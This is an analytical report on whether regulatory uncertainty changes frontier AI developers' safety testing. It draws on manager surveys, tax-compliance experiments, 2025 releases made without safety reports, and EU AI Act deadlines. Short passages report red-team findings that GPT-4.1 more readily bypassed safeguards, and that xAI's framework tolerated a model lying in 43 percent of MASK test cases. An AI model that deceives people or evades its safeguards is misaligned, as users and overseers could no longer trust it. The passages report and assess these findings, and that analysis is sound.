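Two proposed laws might each impose a burden of 1 on a developer. If one has a 90 percent chance of passing and the other a 10 percent chance, the expected burden is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.18. If both have a 50 percent chance, the expected burden is the same, but the uncertainty is 0.50. A researcher who saw developers test less in the 50–50 case could attribute the difference to uncertainty with more confidence than they could using any newspaper count.

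The laws often won't survive or fall independently, because a federal bill could displace several state laws at once. If two laws each have a 50 percent chance of surviving, but will either both survive or both fall, the developer faces a burden of 2 or 0, and the uncertainty rises to 1.00. The forecasters would therefore also have to estimate the chance that the laws fall together.

These formulas treat a law as a fixed cost, so they leave out doubt about what it requires. One could measure that doubt by asking several lawyers to independently list the tests a law requires of a particular developer. The more their lists differ, the less clear the law is. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of enforcement may also differ from a developer's own.

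The costs would differ between developers, since not all of them sell in Europe and California's strictest duties apply only above a certain revenue. Because of these differences, a researcher could add a month effect to remove influences common to all developers, as Baker and colleagues do for American companies. The sample would still be small, with few developers and only a few years of data.

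Researchers would also need a better record of safety practices. A count of system cards would measure publication rather than testing, much as fraud records measure only the fraud that is detected. It would be more useful to know when each test began and ended, how many staff hours it took and how long outside evaluators had access to the model.

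## Experiments on managers and taxpayers who face unsettled rules

An experimenter can randomly assign people to face different rules, whereas a newspaper index has the same value for every company. Because the assignment is random, the economy and competitors' plans can't explain a difference between the groups. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with frontier AI developers, but researchers have run them with American managers whose companies might use AI and with people playing taxpayers in a laboratory.

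### Telling managers about AI laws

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 managers online in August 2019. All worked in American healthcare, transport or retail firms with at least 50 employees. Everyone first read that companies were adopting AI quickly. The next paragraph differed between five groups of roughly equal size:

- One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies disclose how their AI systems work and how they affect safety, bias and privacy.
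- Another read about its own industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare.
- Another read that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights already covers AI.
- Another read about California's new consumer privacy law.
- The control group read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law.

The managers then stated how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would use AI for in the following year. They also divided an AI budget among six uses and rated the importance of five ethical issues. The table shows the difference between each group and the control group, with an asterisk marking differences significant at the 5 percent level.

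| Text shown | Processes using AI | Safety | Privacy | Bias | Transparency | Budget share for AI strategy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI bill | −0.55\* | 0.24\* | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | +3.0\* |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 | 0.30\* | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22\* | +2.2 |
| Existing law | −0.62\* | 0.25\* | 0.22\* | 0.01 | 0.16 | +2.7 |
| Privacy law | −0.44\* | 0.19\* | 0.23\* | 0.13 | 0.16 | +0.4 |

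The average manager planned to use AI in 3.4 processes, so the general bill cut planned adoption by about 16 percent, and the reminder of existing law cut it by about 18 percent. The ratings are in standard deviations of an underlying scale of concern, so a rise of 0.24 would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile, a modest change.

None of the texts clearly raised the importance of the fifth issue, layoffs. Across all five issues, seven of the 20 comparisons are significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about one expected by chance. Some rise in concern is therefore credible, most clearly for safety.

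*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version by the same four researchers, reports the same trade-off between more concern and less adoption. The trade-off is between group averages, so the managers who became more worried about safety may not be the ones who planned to use less AI.

### What the managers were reacting to

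The managers who read about the general bill read that it was "expected to go into effect in 2020", but it stalled in Congress (Larsen and Lee 2022, *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*). The text therefore made a law sound more likely than it was, and may have left some managers less uncertain than before. Most of the other texts also gave 2020 as the date, because Lee and colleagues didn't want managers to differ in their guesses about timing. The experiment measures the effect of bringing regulation to a manager's attention.

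The reminder of existing law comes closest to testing the effect of uncertainty, because it announced no new rules. Lee and colleagues think it reduced adoption because managers didn't know how old laws would apply to AI. But they never asked managers how sure they were, and a manager certain of being sued would also adopt less. The reminder reduced adoption by only 0.24 processes more than the industry regulator treatment did, which is about the standard error of either estimate.

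Two results for single industries hint at other explanations. Transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, yet they rated safety 0.57 standard deviations higher than the control group did. Reading about vehicle safety standards may have made them think about safety, even though the text described light regulation. Retail managers who read about the general bill became less concerned about privacy, by 0.25 standard deviations, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a broad law would make the rules clearer. However, these are two of 60 comparisons by industry. Five are significant at the 5 percent level, and chance would produce about three.

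Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that it measured intentions rather than behaviour. The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey and had nothing at stake. Some answers also look unreliable. More than a fifth of the managers put their firm's yearly revenue below $1 million, which is less than $20,000 per worker for a firm with 50 employees.

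The four texts reduced planned adoption by about 16 to 21 percent among firms with revenue below $10 million. The estimated reductions among larger firms were 2 to 11 percent, and none was distinguishable from zero. Managers' concern about safety rose by similar amounts in small and large firms after the general bill and the reminder of existing law, but by less in large firms after the other two texts. None of the increases in large firms was significant at the 5 percent level. If this pattern extends to companies as large as the frontier developers, the prospect of a law might make their managers think somewhat more about safety without making them much less eager to use AI.

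Using AI in fewer processes is very different from testing a model for safety. It limits a hospital's own exposure but doesn't make the underlying model any safer. The managers also didn't clearly plan to spend more on AI overall. They moved money toward strategy, mostly from staff training and purchased software. The published abstract describes this strategy spending as "including ethical issues", but the budget category in the working paper was a strategy "compatible with the company's overall business strategy", so a manager could have had lobbying in mind as easily as testing.

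### Taxpayers who don't know the odds

In a typical laboratory tax experiment, participants earn income, choose how much of it to report and pay tax on that amount. The experimenter audits some of them at random and fines any found to have reported too little. Real money is at stake, though usually not much. The experimenter can widen the range of possible audit rates while keeping the average the same.

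In theory, widening that range should change nothing. Suppose that evading tax gains a participant 30 without an audit and loses 60 with one. At an audit rate of 10 percent, evasion is worth

0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60 = 21.

If the audit rate is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, evasion is worth 25.5 or 16.5, which again averages 21. The overall chance of losing 60 is still 10 percent, so the gamble is the same even for someone who dislikes risk. A participant who reports more when the audit rate is unknown must either misjudge the odds or dislike not knowing them. Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion.

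Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992), in *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, made tax rates, fines and audit rates uncertain. Uncertainty about audits raised compliance when participants believed that their own payments had no effect on public spending. Uncertainty is usually reported to have lowered compliance when taxes paid for a good that the whole group shared. This second result calls for more caution because group members react to one another, so the experiment provides fewer independent observations.

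The reversal may occur because some people pay their share only if they expect others to pay, and when penalties are unclear, they can't be confident that others will. AI safety is somewhat similar. A developer's tests protect the public and rivals that would suffer from the backlash to an accident, but the developer may be reluctant to pay for them if competitors don't test too. The shared-good condition may therefore be the better guide to AI, though its result is less well established.

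Spicer and Thomas found in 1982 that the audit rate had less effect on how much tax people evaded when their information about the rate was vaguer. This resembles the Clean Air Act evidence, in which inspections clearly affected investment only after the law had passed. If AI developers are similar, hiring more inspectors would have little effect until developers had some idea of how often to expect them. Official announcements might not give them that idea. Alm, Jackson and McKee (2004), in *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance*, found that official news of audit results may not raise compliance, but word passed between taxpayers does.

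### When the amount owed is unclear

An unclear audit rate corresponds to doubt about enforcement. In *Experimental Evidence on Taxpayer Reporting under Uncertainty*, Beck, Davis and Jung studied something closer to doubt about what a rule requires. Participants in their three experiments were uncertain about their taxable income, and the effect of this uncertainty depended on the penalty and the audit rate.

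A calculation shows how that can happen. Let *a* be the chance of an audit and *k* the penalty as a multiple of the unpaid tax, and suppose that an audit also refunds any overpayment. Reporting one more dollar costs the taxpayer the tax on that dollar only if there is no audit. It saves the penalty only if there is an audit and true income turns out to be higher than the report. The cheapest report on average is the one at which

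Pr(true income > report) = (1 − *a*) / (*ak*).

If *a* is 50 percent and *k* is 4, this probability is 25 percent. A taxpayer who knows only that income is between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely, reports 110. If the range widens to between 60 and 140, average income is still 100, but the report rises to 120. With a lighter penalty, where *k* is 1.25, the probability is 80 percent, and the same change lowers the report from 88 to 76. Like a firm that aims at an unclear safety standard, the taxpayer benefits from leaving a margin when the penalty is heavy and from gambling when it is light.

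Participants in these experiments can do little besides report more or less, whereas a company can also pay lawyers to find a favourable reading of the rule. *Does an Uncertain Tax System Encourage "Aggressive Tax Planning"?* (2014) concludes that theory gives many reasons to expect more such planning under uncertainty, especially when social norms and other group motives also matter. Uncertainty could therefore make individuals more honest and still lead companies to look harder for favourable readings.

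In these experiments, students evade taxes more often than working people and respond more to changes in fines. An AI company with a legal department may not behave like either group.

### An experiment on AI developers

A more direct experiment would recruit the people who set testing schedules and release dates at frontier developers, such as safety leads, in-house lawyers and product managers. Each would plan testing for the same fictional model under two rules, presented in random order. Under the first, the developer must commission an outside evaluation or pay a $50 million penalty. Under the second, there is a 50 percent chance that the evaluation will be required, and the penalty for skipping it would then be $100 million. The expected penalty is the same, so a difference in planned testing would come from the uncertainty.

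Other pairs could vary the date or the content of the duty. Content is the hardest to vary fairly, because a vague duty to carry out an "adequate" evaluation may sound milder than a list of named tests. The researchers could first ask several lawyers what "adequate" requires, and then base the list on their average answer. They could also tell half of the participants that a competitor is about to release a similar model, to test whether competition changes the effect of uncertainty.

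Participants would choose how many weeks to test, which tests to run, when to release the model and whether to change the company's safety framework. They should also estimate the chance of enforcement, which the manager survey didn't cover.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5 percent level, a study with two separate groups needs about 390 people in each. If every person judges both rules, the number needed is about

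7.84 × 2(1 − ρ) / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. With *d* at 0.2 and ρ at 0.7, about 118 people would be enough. The true number would be higher, because colleagues at the same company tend to think alike.

Participants would also know that legislators might read the results. A company that wants a single federal rule has a reason to report that uncertainty harms its testing, whether or not that is true.

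A regulator could avoid relying on such answers by issuing its guidance in random order. Suppose twelve developers each have six unclear duties. The regulator gives each developer guidance on three of them, chosen at random, and guidance on the rest six months later. Researchers then compare the staff hours each company spends on the clarified duties and on the others. The guidance would have to require about as much as the companies already expected. Otherwise, it would change strictness as well as uncertainty.

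This comparison could still be misleading if developers moved staff from the unclear duties to the clear ones. Shifting 100 hours this way would widen the gap between the two by 200 hours without changing a developer's total safety work. To check for this, the regulator could clarify one duty early for some developers and five for others, and the researchers could compare the two groups' total hours.

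## AI models released in 2025 without a safety report or with shortened testing

The evidence about frontier developers is observational. Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without the usual safety report. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. US AI policy was changing at the time, so regulatory uncertainty is a possible cause, but the evidence for competition is stronger. No law then penalised developers for a missing report.

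### What was missing

| Date in 2025 | Event | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page model card on April 16, 22 days later | The release was "experimental" and a report was "forthcoming" |
| April 11 | The Financial Times reports shorter testing at OpenAI | Does not apply | OpenAI pointed to its updated safety framework |
| April 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 | None | GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" |
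| July 9 | xAI releases Grok 4 | None at launch; the model card bears the date August 20, 42 days later | xAI didn't answer questions, but an adviser said it had tested the model |

Promptfoo (2025), a company that tests AI models, gives the launch date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the other date. The "experimental" explanation comes from TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). On April 2 a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before releasing it, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

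Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left the results of dangerous-capability tests for later reports. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished testing, or might have finished and decided to hold the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Only the first would mean that Google had delayed the precaution itself and not just the publication of its results. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate".

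AllSides (2025), which carries the opening of a TechCrunch article, and CyberScoop confirm that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety results it had published. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse.

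*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) found that the model still had no safety report eight days after its release. The release date comes from Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) later supplied some. On a test of practical virology, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests. However, the card describes the versions on sale in August and doesn't date the tests or the filters. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse only in late August. The card therefore can't show which precautions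 xAI had taken by July 9.

The articles about OpenAI's reduced testing time all summarise the same Financial Times report, so the evidence is thinner than their number suggests. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that testing time fell from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson referred to the company's new framework.

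The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. Testers can reuse some of their earlier work, and the number of days doesn't account for how many people worked on the tests. But the report also described fewer resources and less thorough testing, which more efficient methods alone wouldn't explain.

### The rules and promises of 2025

No binding rule required these companies to publish a safety report when they released the models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government, but not with the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's requirements for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August, after all three releases.

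In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, pledged at the White House to publish reports on their most powerful new models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies intended to keep these pledges until regulation on the same issues came into force. The pledges also remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Because the companies had made them for the period before such regulation existed, uncertainty about future law was no reason to abandon them.

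The original pledge covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Nolan and Kahn point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, because Google called it the most capable model yet. GPT-4.1 probably didn't qualify if OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger. OpenAI's explanation is therefore a fair reading of its promise, though a model behind the frontier can still be riskier than the one it replaces.

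xAI never signed the White House pledges, but it did sign the commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to disclose their models' capabilities and be open about their risk assessments. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. xAI didn't publicly claim either exception for Grok 4. The text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* also let companies change their approach, provided that they explained why in public.

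### How well developers kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence that it met the indicator by December 31, 2024. The average score was 53 percent.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
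| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of the other ten | 40.7% |

Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 decisions. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so the indicators left much room for judgment. The whole team settled the disagreements. The average also includes some easy points, since fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

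The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its models well but kept the details secret would score zero for security. The average security score was 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also didn't score the companies before they made the pledges, so the study can't show that the pledges changed anything. OpenAI came first and Google third, but both released a model without a report within four months of the cutoff date.

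The Seoul commitments also required companies to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of that promise.

Publishing a safety framework doesn't necessarily commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not due only to criteria that no AI company could meet.

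Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written commitments, not their conduct. They found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development. According to the LessWrong critique, xAI's framework accepted a model that lied in up to half of the cases on a test called MASK. Grok 4's rate was 43 percent, within that limit. Companies can easily keep commitments this loose, so a regulator would achieve little by enforcing them.

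### Uncertain law, missing law and competition

None of the companies' public explanations for these four cases mentions regulation. xAI comes closest, writing in the Grok 4 model card that transparency can help governments "enact sensible legislation". This is weak evidence that regulation played no role, since a company that published less because it expected weaker rules would probably not say so.

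The timing of the releases is more informative, because knowing the future of the law would not have changed what the companies risked by leaving out a report. OpenAI would have faced no penalty for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, whether it knew that a law would require reports from the following January or that no such law would ever come. The companies also had little to gain by delaying a report. If Google had already run its tests, as it said, putting off the report would have saved it little money.

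Expected regulation could still have mattered indirectly if the companies had been publishing reports partly to forestall a law. The Trump administration had signalled a lighter approach to AI regulation, and Nolan and Kahn suggest that political change may have contributed to the retreat. If it did, the companies were probably responding to a lower chance of strict rules, and they may even have become less uncertain about future rules.

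Safety reporting continued after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI published its *GPT-4.5 System Card* the next month. Nolan reports that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without disclosing safety tests, so Grok 4 continued an existing practice.

No US law required public safety reports in 2023 or 2024, but developers usually published them. The absence of a binding rule therefore explains why companies could leave out a report without paying a fine, but not why they did so in these cases. Something else must have changed or differed between the models.

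Competition is the best-supported explanation for the missing reports and shortened testing. Accounts of OpenAI's shorter testing attribute it to a race with Google, Meta and xAI. TechCrunch linked Google's missing reports to its faster pace of releases. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. However, she and Bankston were outside observers who had not seen the companies' internal decisions.

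According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found that several other companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry.

Competition explains shortened testing better than it explains a missing report. A company afraid of losing a week to a rival has reason to test less before release, or to release a model first and write the report afterwards, as Google did. But OpenAI could have published a report on GPT-4.1 in May without delaying anything. It seems more likely that OpenAI considered the model too minor to need one, or preferred to spend staff time on other models.

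### Different choices under the same rules

Uncertainty that affects every developer equally can't by itself explain why they behaved differently. On April 16, two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which reported that an internal safety group had reviewed the test results and found both models below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. No rule had changed in between. OpenAI apparently treated the two releases differently because it considered only the second to be at the frontier.

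Google also made different choices within a few months. In May 2025 it delayed the wider release of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote in its blog post *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations because Deep Think was defining the frontier. It faced much the same legal uncertainty and the same rivals as in March, so neither had forced it to release first and report later that month.

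Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasts Google's missing report with the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published. However, earlier in 2025, OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after the tool's release, and critics called Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

These comparisons don't rule out that uncertainty played a role, because companies may respond to it differently. For example, a company with more business in Europe had more reason to prepare for the EU's rules. But differences between companies wouldn't explain the contrast between GPT-4.1 and o3, which the same company released in the same week.

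xAI changed its practice in August 2025. It published xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) on August 26, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on September 19 and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on November 17. In all three it said that it had tested the model before release. The change began in the month when the EU's duties started, and the Grok 4 card mentions customers in the EU. It also followed weeks of public criticism, including from an Anthropic researcher who called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless". Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, had its own reason to press for better safeguards, having found the model less aligned than others it offered. The dates alone can't separate these influences.

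xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is the clearest sign of a developer responding to law that year. It is dated December 31, 2025, the day before California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The timing suggests that xAI was preparing for a known deadline and saw no need to finish early.

### Release reports in 2026

By 2026 developers were publishing safety reports even on some modest updates. OpenAI had already published one for GPT-5.1, an update to GPT-5. The *GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum* added tests for how the model responds to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and to users who become emotionally dependent on it. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, so the addendum doesn't show that OpenAI would now publish a report on a model like GPT-4.1.

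xAI's reports varied more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is organised around malicious use and loss of control, with separate tests for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July the company, now also trading as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that it launched on July 9 without a model card. The byline appears to belong to an AI writer, so the claim needs better support, but a card was online by July 17. SB 53 requires a report by the time of release, so even a gap of eight days could matter legally.

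SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says its main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August, stresses that the company wants to preserve legitimate uses and warns against relying on the model for high-stakes decisions without human oversight. A card with these aims can still contain safety results, but the emphasis has changed since April.

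In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, which covers much more than release reports, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

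## The EU AI Act: disputed guidance, grace periods and postponed duties

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, began on August 2, 2025, a few weeks after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Developers had known the date for a year, but the final Code of Practice, the main guide to meeting the duties, came out only on July 10, 23 days before they began. For the first year after the duties began, the European Commission could not punish a developer that misjudged what the Act required.

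In 2026 the EU postponed a different set of duties, which mostly concern companies that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The postponement did not give frontier developers more time to test their models, though someone who heard that the AI Act was delayed could easily think it did.

### What applies to frontier developers, and when

| Date | What begins | Does it bind frontier developers? |
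|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Yes |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Yes |
| December 2, 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | Yes, if their products generate such content |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 | Yes |
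| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on August 2, 2026 | Only if they sell such systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Only if they sell such systems |

According to Kodama and Chen, the strictest model duties apply to a developer that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale ("systemic") risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

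The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the high-risk duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more costly for companies.

Two other parts of the amendment do affect frontier developers. Providers of products already on the market got four more months to start marking AI-generated content. From December 2, 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company whose general-purpose product could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the production of this material, so the standard can rise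 as competitors improve theirs.

Companies that sell high-risk systems had to plan for two possible deadlines. According to AI CERTs (2026), a certification vendor, the Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and political agreement followed on May 7, 2026. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline of August 2, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The old deadline therefore remained legally in force for 250 days after the proposal.

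Compliance spending was already slowing in January 2026, and the companies that slowed down turned out to be right, because the EU postponed the deadline. A company that finished preparing just before the old deadline would have spent the money 16 months early. More companies may therefore wait the next time the EU sets a deadline. Frontier developers could instead conclude that they shouldn't count on a delay, since legislators left the duties on their models in place when they reopened the Act.

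### What the Code adds to the Act

The Code's safety and security chapter adds some detail to the Act's general duty to evaluate a model. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Developers must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week in early 2025, so following this recommendation could change testing schedules considerably.

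Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing leaves some legal doubt because, according to the 2026 amendment, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so a developer that follows one is not legally presumed to have met the law.

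Developers stand to gain more from a reduced fine under the EU AI Act than under California's SB 53, because the Act's maximum fines are higher. The Act caps fines for breaching the general-purpose model duties at 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A fine that large could make extra care worthwhile for a developer that is unsure of the standard.

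That depends on whether the developer expects the Commission to impose such fines. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. A developer might therefore conclude that the Commission would hesitate to fine an American company heavily.

Some developers were preparing before the Code was final. At a Dublin panel covered by IAPP (2025), the news service of a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Anthropic's Ronan Davy told companies to accept some ambiguity and expect to keep revising their compliance programmes. OpenAI's Emma Redmond said the company wanted to better understand how parts of the Code would work in practice. Neither gave uncertainty as a reason to wait, though a company lawyer would be unlikely to do so at a public event.

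### Signing, refusing and withholding

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported 26 initial signatories on August 1, 2025. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter.

Signing the Code clearly changed the legal position of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether it changed their safety practices, because all three already had safety frameworks and tested their models, and a signature alone is not evidence of a change. Outside evaluation is the best place to look for one, since developers had done it less consistently than internal testing. For example, if outside evaluators had typically had five days with a model before August 2025 and twenty afterwards, the Code would be a plausible cause.

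xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported on July 31. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must show the Commission in some other way that it does. Uncertainty doesn't explain this choice well. The three chapters came out together and had the same legal status, and Outlook Business (2025) reports that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. It seems to have objected to what those chapters required.

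xAI's safety reporting did improve soon after it signed. This is the clearest case of a practice changing at about the same time as a legal position, but public criticism of Grok 4 may have led to both.

Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainty, even though companies that decline it give up the legal certainty it offers. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects such a company to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

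Meta may have thought that signing the Code would commit it to more than the Act requires. By not signing, it stayed free to argue for a less demanding reading of the Act, though it could not know whether the European Commission would accept one. Waiting also let it keep the option of signing later, since the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline and enforcement was a year away. But Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, a month after enforcement powers began. If it had only been waiting for enforcement, it would probably have signed by then. Either it objected to what the Code required or it was confident in its own way of complying.

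None of this shows that Meta tests its models less. Its refusal changed how it must prove compliance, not which duties it has.

Meta also decided not to release an advanced model in the EU, blaming regulatory uncertainty (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*). This fits the pattern that GovAI found at Meta, but GovAI pointed to data protection as the explanation, so privacy law could have mattered more than the AI Act. Even if Meta had tested the model thoroughly, it could still have been unsure whether European officials would accept how the model was trained.

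### Two extra years for older models

Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into line with the Act if they put it on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Models launched on or after that date have no grace period, so a developer could gain two years free of the duties by launching just before it.

The practical advantage of an early launch was limited. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission couldn't request information, demand access or recall a model until August 2026, even if the model already had to comply. Launching early therefore gained little for a model the developer planned to replace within a year. xAI, for example, followed Grok 4 with Grok 4.1 after four months. An early launch helped most with a model that would still be selling well between August 2026 and August 2027.

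Because of the grace period, a developer that withdraws an older model before August 2027 never has to make it comply.

xAI launched its Grok 4 model 24 days before the grace period's cutoff. Competition explains that timing at least as well as a wish to use the grace period does. xAI later published Grok 4's model card almost two years before the model had to meet the Act's requirements, which is hard to explain if it had hurried the launch to escape them.

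One launch can't show what developers in general did. A better test would compare the number of launches in the weeks before and after August 2, 2025, much as researchers compared truck sales before and after the 2007 engine standard. If developers were responding to the Act, the early launches should be concentrated among models they sold in Europe. GovAI's data on European releases could supply part of the comparison. With so few developers, though, two or three extra launches in July could be due to chance or to developers responding to each other's launches.

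The exemption might also discourage improvements. Under the 2026 amendment, further copies of an existing type and model of high-risk system keep their exemption unless the design changes significantly. The amendment leaves the grace period for general-purpose models unchanged. If a substantial update legally made an old model a new one, its developer would have a reason to put off fixing a safety fault until 2027. Owners of old American power plants had a similar reason to avoid major upgrades, which could end their exemption.

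### Lawful and borderline ways around the Act

A company can reduce its duties without openly breaking the law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. By their definition, it must comply with the letter of the Act, run against its purpose and be worth the company's while. They group the possible methods by what the company is trying to escape:

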